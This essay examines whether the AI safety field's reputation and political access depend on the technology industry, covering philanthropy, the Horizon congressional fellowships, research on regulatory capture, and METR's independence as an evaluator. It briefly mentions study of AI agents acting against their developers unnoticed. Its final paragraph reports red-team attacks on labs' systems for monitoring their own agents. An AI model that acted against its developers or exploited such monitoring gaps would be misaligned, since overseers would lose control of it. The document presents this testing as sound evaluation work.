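# Does the AI safety field's reputation and political access depend on the technology industry?

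## How the AI safety field is tied to the companies it warns about

The AI safety field is a loose group of researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some work in universities and charities, and others work at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (called "labs" in the industry). The field's main concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of the people who warn about such an AI have worked for the companies that might build it, been paid by them and made friends there, and some founded those companies. People in the field disagree about whether this closeness helps them get a hearing in government or makes their warnings harder to believe, and so do the field's critics.

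The AI safety field has no clear boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the term is used more narrowly than its simplest definition, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. People in the field tend to mean preventing catastrophes from future systems. Researchers who study harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring software, mostly belong to a separate community called AI ethics, and relations between the two are often poor. Governments use "safety" in both senses. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, contrasts a 2022 White House blueprint, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with a later California bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses.

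### From online forums to the founding of the labs

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, begins its history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. It reversed course in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might kill everyone. Yudkowsky's essays attracted readers who became known as rationalists. They met on a shared blog, LessWrong, and valued inconvenient truths and numerical estimates. In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, which had similar concerns, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought them to a much larger public.

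Most of the AI safety field's later recruits and money came through effective altruism (EA), a neighbouring movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Early effective altruists cared mainly about causes such as malaria nets and deworming pills. But they ranked causes by importance, tractability and neglect, and extinction from AI ranked highly because it threatened everyone alive and everyone who might ever live, and hardly anybody was working on it in the early 2010s.

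The field has been involved with the companies almost from the start. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit working on AI risk, and then joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in committing $1 billion to OpenAI, then entirely a nonprofit. Two safety researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each led its safety team for a while.

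Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI that people in the field still argue about. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Its grant record, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), puts the sum at $30 million over three years. In return, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where Open Philanthropy said he and one other member would oversee the company's safety and governance work. The foundation disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A few months later, it generally stopped including such disclosures in its public write-ups.

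Opponents of the grant think it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps a little later, and that the foundation at least got some say over safety. Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can settle this because the answer depends on what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

Both researchers left OpenAI after 2020. Amodei started Anthropic with others from OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, invested in its first big funding round. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The field has been split over the labs ever since. Some people in it think OpenAI and Anthropic are more careful than the rivals who would otherwise lead, while others hold the two companies chiefly responsible for the AI race.

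### Money, jobs and a shared story

Three kinds of tie now run between the field and the companies: money, employment and framing.

Most of the field's money comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, not from the companies themselves. By Campos and Schiff's count, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given the field $330 million by 2023. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports more than $205 million in further giving since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.) Some technology money pays for policy work, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place advisers in US government offices. One fairly innocent reason for this dependence is that federal science agencies have shown little interest in this research.

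Companies also make grants to outside researchers, and their employees give privately. Staff giving could be substantial, because many effective altruists work at the labs and their movement asks them to pledge a tenth of their income. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the field, suggested in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that an Anthropic employee working on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act on human values) might earn $400,000. An employee with that income who kept the pledge would give away $40,000 a year.

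Donors' friendships may affect what gets funded. Campos and Schiff suspect that core organisations may hesitate to fund work that industry leaders would see as too hostile, though they name no grant that was rejected for this reason. Ahmed observes that the people who want to stop AI development outright are not particularly well funded. This is consistent with the suspicion, but it could also be because funders think stopping is a bad or hopeless idea.

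Employment ties people in the field to AI companies more tightly than grants do. The companies run their own safety teams, which attract researchers partly because only a company's staff can get full access to its newest models. People also move between labs, outside evaluators, funders and government. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models or reviews their safety claims. According to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has also hired from Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano, who has also worked at a lab, went on to head safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. People in the field told Transformer that colleagues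 generally handle such conflicts in good faith, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

The shared framing of AI is the hardest tie to see, because it requires no payment. Companies and advocates both describe AI as immensely powerful and possibly catastrophic, which is an unusual way for an industry to describe its own product. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors signed it, but Campos and Schiff credit much of the press coverage to the signatures of the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies.

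Critics accuse AI executives of what Transformer calls "safety-washing", which means saying that the technology could do grievous harm, then presenting themselves as the responsible people who should build it first. According to Ahmed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru goes further and argues that even campaigners who want AI stopped are advertising it, because they tell everyone how powerful it is.

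The history counts against the simplest version of this charge. Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the field, told Hendrix (2024) in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic, whose founders picked up their ideas about superintelligence from this milieu before they had anything to sell. A belief is less suspect if someone held it before they could profit from it. But the belief is now useful to the companies, and a listener in 2026 cannot easily separate the warning from their interest in it.

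### How the field recruits and funds itself

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) asked how the AI safety community builds and maintains itself. They treat effective altruists, existential-risk researchers and related groups as one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. Its "epistemic culture" is the set of practices that sustains it. They studied those practices in four places: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

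Ahmed told Overthink that they began with the grantees of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up in 2022, and with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice site popular among effective altruists. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field. A companion project, presented at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, covered the working practices of alignment researchers.

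Recruitment follows a fairly regular path. A student of computer science, mathematics or physics, or occasionally philosophy, joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence* and two or three other standard books. The student then finds the field's forums and 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs that might reduce the risk from AI, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. The path that leads people to worry about the companies can therefore also lead them to work there. Students still follow it. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), in the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine, describes a revived effective altruism club there and the determination of students like its members to rescue humanity from AI.

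On the forums, members post research without peer review and build on each other's posts within days. This speed reduces outside scrutiny. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 28%, so citing such checks is unlikely to be common.

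Grants reached well beyond people who believed in the field's cause. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. When a philosopher asked whether the field discloses its backers, as researchers with tobacco money must, Ahmed cited forum posts, found with colleagues, in which people advised each other to do the opposite and play down a project's links to EA.

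The study is good evidence of how ideas and people circulate, but weaker evidence of whether the ties bias anyone's judgement. Because it starts from one donor's grantees, it naturally finds people whom money connects, and none of its four sites offers a comparison with similar researchers who took no such money. Ahmed is also an open critic who thinks that attention to speculative dangers has crowded out present ones, and so deserves credit for reporting that most of the interviewees seemed very earnest and that quite a few did not consider themselves effective altruists.

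### Reputation and political access

These ties might affect both the field's reputation and its political access, which are easy to confuse. An advocate's reputation is how competent and honest a given audience believes them to be, and it can vary greatly between audiences. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". But in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field.

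Political access is the ability to be heard by policymakers, through meetings, staff posts, testimony, drafting or campaign support. In the United States, campaign support often runs through super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without naming its donors. Both sides want access partly because of the fight over preemption. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so a single act of Congress could undo years of work in the states.

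Access can rise while reputation falls. In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, which badly embarrassed EA because he was its most famous donor. Ahmed and colleagues note that within about a year, policymakers in America and Europe were asking this same community for solutions. ChatGPT, released the same month as the bankruptcy, probably did more for the field's access than anything the field did. Something like the reverse happened in 2026. Anthropic quarrelled with the White House that year, and by September Trump administration officials were publicly denouncing EA, yet Nolan and Forlini cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll is only a rough guide to reputation, since people can agree with a warning and distrust whoever gives it.

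### Four possible answers

There are four main hypotheses about how these ties affect the field's reputation and political access. More than one could be true, and one might hold for Congress and another for voters.

The AI safety field may get its political access through the technology industry. Politicians want to hear from the people who build the technology, and safety advocates may get meetings because they are those people's colleagues, grantees or former employees. If so, advocates should get more meetings when a company or a donor with technology wealth backs them, and fewer when the backing ends, even if their arguments stay the same. The theory would be weaker if groups without any industry money or staff got just as many meetings, or if their bills became law despite the companies' united opposition.

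A gloomier view is that ties to the industry destroy credibility. People discount a warning from someone who gains by it, and they may suspect regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the industry it is meant to restrain. Opponents of regulation will bring up an advocate's funders whatever they privately think, so their attacks are weak evidence for this view. Better evidence would be someone who was open to persuasion, learned of the tie and then believed the same message less. The view is wrong if audiences don't care who paid, or if they trust company insiders most because insiders know the systems.

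Advocates may also give up some reputation to gain access, or the reverse. Under this explanation, those who take an industry job or grant get meetings with officials but lose some trust, while those who resign and speak freely gain trust but lose access to government. Reputation and access should therefore move in opposite directions after the same decision. A few advocates who gained or lost both by leaving a company would be some evidence against this explanation.

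Finally, industry ties may matter much less than public opinion and events. Campos and Schiff describe a movement of experts and wealthy donors whose cause drew little public attention until the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 made AI widely visible. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the field for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety into political action, which implies that the power it lacks would come from voters. If so, a new product, an accident or an election should help or hurt advocates alike, whether or not they have industry ties. It would count against this explanation if two groups had the same message at the same time and their industry ties, or lack of them, determined which one got a meeting. Clean comparisons of this kind are rare because companies and funders tend to back people who were already good at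 getting heard.

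## Advisers paid by a technology fortune, 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, pays the salaries of AI and biotechnology experts while they work as advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its first funding came from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, through Open Philanthropy. The arrangement put advisers on Senate staff, whereas most of the AI safety field's ties to technology money can at best help an advocate get a meeting with a senator. Politico reported on it in October 2023, and critics were still attacking it two years later.

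### How a fellow reached a senator's office

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea for a fellowship while recruiting for a Georgetown University think tank, whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many people who knew the technology well were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship for such people, and Zwetsloot ran it before he had his own nonprofit.

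The first class had 15 fellows and cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record (2022). Ten fellows went to think tanks and other organisations outside government, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, one of them to the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat.

Fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay well below private-sector levels because he wanted people who would later stay on for a government salary.

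Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, explains that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the federal government. A senator can therefore get a full-time AI specialist for free, which is a tempting offer. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a Founders Pledge evaluation that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government. It also quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

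### Politico's report and the critics' inference

According to Lazzaro, Politico found more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, some of them in influential offices. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, helped mainly by three senators: Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three senators had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed requiring licences for AI developers. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in making AI rules.

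Lazzaro calls this influence covert, which is a bit unfair. Open Philanthropy's public grants database lists the first fellows and their hosts. Horizon also announced in a summer 2023 post, which the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced, that its new fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

The critics argued that Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the fellows it paid for were part of a network that pressed Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. They reasoned that while Congress worried about those risks, it would neglect rules on present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the companies would escape regulation that could cost them money now.

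Until 2021 Holden Karnofsky held the OpenAI board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant, and Anthropic, whose president is his wife, later hired him (Fortune, 2025). Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, so he stood to gain from any rule that favoured it. But the fellows' money came from his foundation, not from either company. Zwetsloot, who had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor, said that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them because of what they saw there.

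Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that it had any say in how Horizon chose, trained or placed its fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine. Zwetsloot described the relationship as hands-off from the start, and said that Horizon turns down donors who want to fund the fellowship to get particular policies. Even without giving orders, though, a funder can shape a programme by choosing which subjects to support. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced AI", two of its own priorities. If Moskovitz had cared most about AI's effect on wages, the same senators might have had free advisers on that subject instead.

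There is much less evidence that fellows pushed concerns about long-term risk. Zwetsloot said that they had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and Russian biotechnology, and that one had helped run a federal programme for free Covid tests and masks. He had reason to choose examples like these. A source close to Horizon, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, said that fellows disagreed about effective altruism and that some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, although people from effective altruism circles may be more likely to apply. A full list of what the fellows worked on would be better evidence than either side's examples.

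The claim that all this spared the companies regulation is the weakest part of the case. It requires some rule on present harms that Congress would have passed if its staff had been thinking about something else, and the critics did not identify one. The companies also had plenty of lobbyists of their own. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the first class of fellows. (A desk in a senator's office may be worth more per dollar than a lobbyist, but probably not 24 times more.)

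Blumenthal's office is also an awkward example for the critics, because he wanted to regulate AI companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji responded that Open Philanthropy favoured licensing because only a few rich companies could cope with it, which would entrench them. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, and would not affect smaller developers. Both effects are possible, because a licence that applies only above a certain level of computing power costs a small start-up nothing until it grows large enough to challenge the leaders, and then becomes a barrier. Which effect would be larger depends on the threshold and the price of the licence, and Congress never enacted the plan.

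In a milder version of the charge, ideas that suit rich people get funded and officials then hear more of them, even if no fellow does a company's bidding. This is quite plausible. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, attract powerful supporters and outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat in January 2024 how such ideas could crowd out other concerns, since every other risk looks insignificant once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility.

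Some officials found the story condescending. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that people there had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Beall had no donor to protect, since his company had taken no philanthropic money, but he did have an interest in defending his record at the Pentagon.

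Politico's report hurt the field's reputation, at least in the political press, on both left and right. The progressive show TYT (2023) presented the fellows as a billionaires' network shaping policy from inside Congress, while the conservative Daily Caller called their funder left-wing. The suspicion spread to other organisations with EA ties. VentureBeat noted that Congress had expressed concern about a planned research partnership between a federal standards agency and the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had longstanding EA ties, had sat on Horizon's advisory board and until the end of 2023 belonged to the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. A week after Politico's report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several other newcomers, well-funded AI think tanks that had opened in recent months,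 most of them with links to EA.

### The same charge in Britain

A month earlier, Politico's European edition had published a similar story, under a headline about Silicon Valley "doomers" shaping the AI plans of Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Sunak was about to host the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the article alleged that advisers with EA links had turned the government's attention towards extinction risk. The online magazine spiked (2023) was ruder, declaring that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", with money from Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

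The summit's emphasis attracted criticism. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, defended the prime minister's ambition but acknowledged complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a gloomy focus. It is much harder to show that EA-linked advisers caused that emphasis.

Sunak had also heard about AI from people more powerful than his advisers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited him together at 10 Downing Street in May 2023 (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk that spring. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June. Under that pressure, he might well have held a safety summit whoever his advisers were, though they may have mattered more for details such as whom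 to invite and which risks to discuss.

The British case fits the theory that the field gets access through the industry at least as well as it fits the story of a takeover by effective altruists, because the company heads could get meetings in Downing Street without anyone's help. It also shows how quickly an election can change things. Labour won power in July 2024, and within two months AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024) asked whether Britain had given up leading on AI safety to adopt more AI at home.

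### More fellows, in both parties

Officials kept taking Horizon's fellows after Politico's report, which suggests the report did not destroy Horizon's credibility with them. The first class in 2022 had 15 people. By early 2026 more than 80 had received placements, according to a Horizon job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. In July 2026 Binghamton University promised applicants a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

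The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by 2025, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. RAND and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows.

Horizon has also found conservative partners. In August 2026 it ran a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Harvard's advertisement to students, *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026), said that people from the previous year's workshop now worked at or with the White House science office, Heritage and the American Enterprise Institute, among others. They had been workshop guests, not paid fellows, and some might have got such jobs anyway.

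Horizon clearly kept its access despite its tie to its donors, but this doesn't prove that officials trust those donors. AI became far more important to Congress after 2023, and an office that needs an expert but can't afford one may not care much who pays. The figures come mostly from Horizon itself, and they leave out any office that turned a fellow down because of the publicity.

Horizon's donors have become harder to identify. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The largest 2024 gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both charities manage donor-advised funds, which let donors put money in and then recommend where it should go. The filings name only the fund. Horizon may now depend less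 on Moskovitz, or his money may be reaching it through these funds.

The Washington Examiner's criticism in 2025 was about computer chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act that August to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, and Horizon's profiles of two other fellows mentioned work on export controls. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that hosts decide what fellows do. The newspaper noted that national security hawks also want export controls, which would be an innocent explanation for the bill.

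Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the laws, and called this a conflict of interest. But companies in the industry have different interests in chip policy. The bill threatened the foreign sales of Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, and might have helped American AI companies by giving them priority for chips, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that American firms were not short of advanced chips. In 2023, critics had feared that fellows would protect technology companies from regulation, but the complaint two years later was about a bill that would restrict one of the largest.

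### Ngo's argument about power

In 2024 Richard Ngo, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that the way the AI safety field operates provokes attacks like these. Ngo calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. Examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments, recruiting students, and favoring people who worry about AI when giving out jobs and grants. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thinks the AI safety field does more than most because its members judge actions by their results, believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and work mainly through elites.

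Other people then resist whoever is gaining power, because they cannot see anyone's motives and a sincere group will often do the same things as a selfish one. They may resist even when the group has good arguments for its policy. Ngo's examples of this backlash include conspiratorial journalism about AI safety and criticism of billionaire philanthropy. He expected the fights to get worse as more people saw that controlling AI was a way to gain power. He advised informing the public, supporting safeguards against anyone gaining too much power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI.

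Horizon is a good test of this advice because it says it supplies competent people without screening them for ideology, yet it still got the backlash. Ngo could reply that outsiders couldn't check that claim and so judged Horizon by its donors, which is roughly what happened.

Ngo asserts that the field seeks power more than other advocates do, but does not measure this. Energy, drug and banking companies all work hard to influence Washington, and a few dozen fellows might look modest by comparison. The backlash may also be a response to the field's aims more than to its power. AI ethics researchers wanted Congress to attend to other harms, and chipmakers want to sell chips, so both would have had reasons to object even if the movement had been much weaker.

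It is also unclear how much harm the backlash does. Ngo concedes that people easily overrate bad publicity, and that avoiding it can do more harm than the publicity itself. Horizon's growth supports that concession. But he argues that damage to a reputation builds up over time, and Forlini reported that by September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Holding back would also not leave power in neutral hands, because the companies would keep lobbying.

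Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, remains active in policy. In July 2026 it announced that it had created a senior post to oversee its work on American AI policy and its relations with government (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

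## Researchers and evaluators who depend on companies

Horizon's fellows depended on a donor who had made his money in technology. Many researchers who study AI depend on the AI companies themselves, often for access to internal data, which is harder to replace than money. Only Anthropic, for example, can let an outsider read its internal data, and it can withdraw that access at any time. A researcher who needs a company's permission may be honest and still tell the public less than one who doesn't.

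### How a company can shape findings without dictating them

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence what researchers learn about their products without committing fraud. A company can fund scientists whose methods and opinions already suit it, without interfering in their work. The paper calls this "industrial selection". Suppose a hundred researchers are evenly split over whether a product is harmful, and the company doubles the budgets of the fifty who think it is safe. Those fifty will publish more, win more promotions and train more students. After a decade, the field will seem more confident that the product is safe, although nobody has changed their mind. Companies can also fund sound research into other causes of a harm linked to their products, as Coca-Cola did with sedentary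 lifestyles and obesity.

A company that controls the data can decide who analyses it and how. In one study, Meta's researchers counted a benefit to users' well-being as significant if chance alone would produce a result that large less than 10% of the time. Studies of the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, were stricter. One found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that chance alone would produce about 1.5% of the time. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but the result would have passed the looser test Meta used for benefits.

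AI companies also decide which outsiders may test an unreleased model or see the records of its training.

Hiring can silence critics even if the company only wants good researchers. The people best able to find a model's faults are often those its developer most wants to hire. Once hired, they usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Critics who hope for a job at the company may also soften their criticism.

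A company that shares confidential information will usually want to read a report before publication. This is reasonable, since a draft might help competitors or hackers. But an author who expects the company to read the draft may leave out something the company would find awkward, and nobody can measure how often this happens.

### Tobacco, capture and safety techniques

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare big technology companies to cigarette makers. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused cancer, American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to support research into smoking and health. They then spent decades funding scientists who helped to keep the link in doubt. The Abdallas argue that technology companies similarly fund academics to look responsible, to gain some influence over universities and scientists' choice of questions, and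 to find sympathetic experts. At four leading North American universities, more than half of the computer science professors whose funding the Abdallas could trace had taken money from big technology companies. This shows that the companies have many opportunities for influence, but not whether the funded professors reached different conclusions from other professors.

Parts of the comparison with tobacco fit AI safety well. AI companies fund outside research, present themselves as responsible and hold much of the evidence about their own products. But tobacco companies paid to create doubt about the danger of smoking, whereas some of the most vocal people warning about AI work for AI companies, including chief executives who have said it might kill everyone.

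This difference matters less than it might seem, because general warnings cost a company much less than specific ones. Anthropic can agree that AI might be catastrophic and still sell it. But a finding that a model it had just released was too dangerous to use would cost it money, and there its interests look much more like a cigarette maker's. An evaluator's worry about AI in general is therefore weak evidence of its independence, and what it publishes about particular models and companies is a better test.

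Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, looked at industry influence on government. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The researchers counted how many interviews raised each channel of influence:

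| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts reflect what the experts noticed or feared, not how much each channel changes policy, and with only 17 interviews the difference between 10 and 9 is not meaningful. Still, more than half of the experts mentioned academics and more than half mentioned information, the two channels that matter most for evaluators.

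In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies also use safety techniques to weaken legal oversight. To avoid an existing privacy law, a company might train a model on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and argue that the law doesn't apply because the records don't describe real people. Companies can also influence future laws by developing their own safety tests and voluntary standards. Legislators deciding how to deal with dangerous models then have a ready-made answer that the companies designed and can change.

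METR, the third-party evaluator, helped develop one such answer, the responsible scaling policy, which it promoted in 2023. Under such a policy, a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted something similar. These policies may have made the companies safer and made legislation seem less urgent. Yew and Judge's argument is most convincing when a company cites its own tests as a reason not to pass a law. It is less convincing about safety techniques in general, because a good test finds dangerous behaviour whatever its funders' motives. Voluntary promises can also give legislators specific measures to make compulsory.

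### METR's money, staff and access

METR tests the abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It also studies whether agents might act against their developers' wishes and whether anyone would notice. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR has taken no money from AI companies, and its rules forbid donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, rich individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without a donor or two if it offended them. However, AI companies do give it a lot of free tokens, the units of text they normally charge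 for.

These rules don't bar investors in AI companies from donating. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his donations. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Schmidt invested in it too. There is no sign that either man has asked METR to speak favorably of Anthropic, and METR has many other donors. But METR accepts money from Anthropic's investors and not from its employees, even though an investor can have a larger financial stake in the company than most employees do.

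METR's staff are also socially close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this unfavourably with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR is too small to check Anthropic and has no powers that Anthropic can't revoke.

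In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the revolving door between companies, funders and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), gives two examples from METR. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but its conflict-of-interest checklist did not mention his old job. One of the people who assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job there at the time. METR truthfully answered "No" to the checklist's question about whether any evaluator also worked for the company. It disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them.

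In return for these complications, METR gets to see things that other outsiders can't. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A researcher who kept more distance from the companies probably couldn't have found them.

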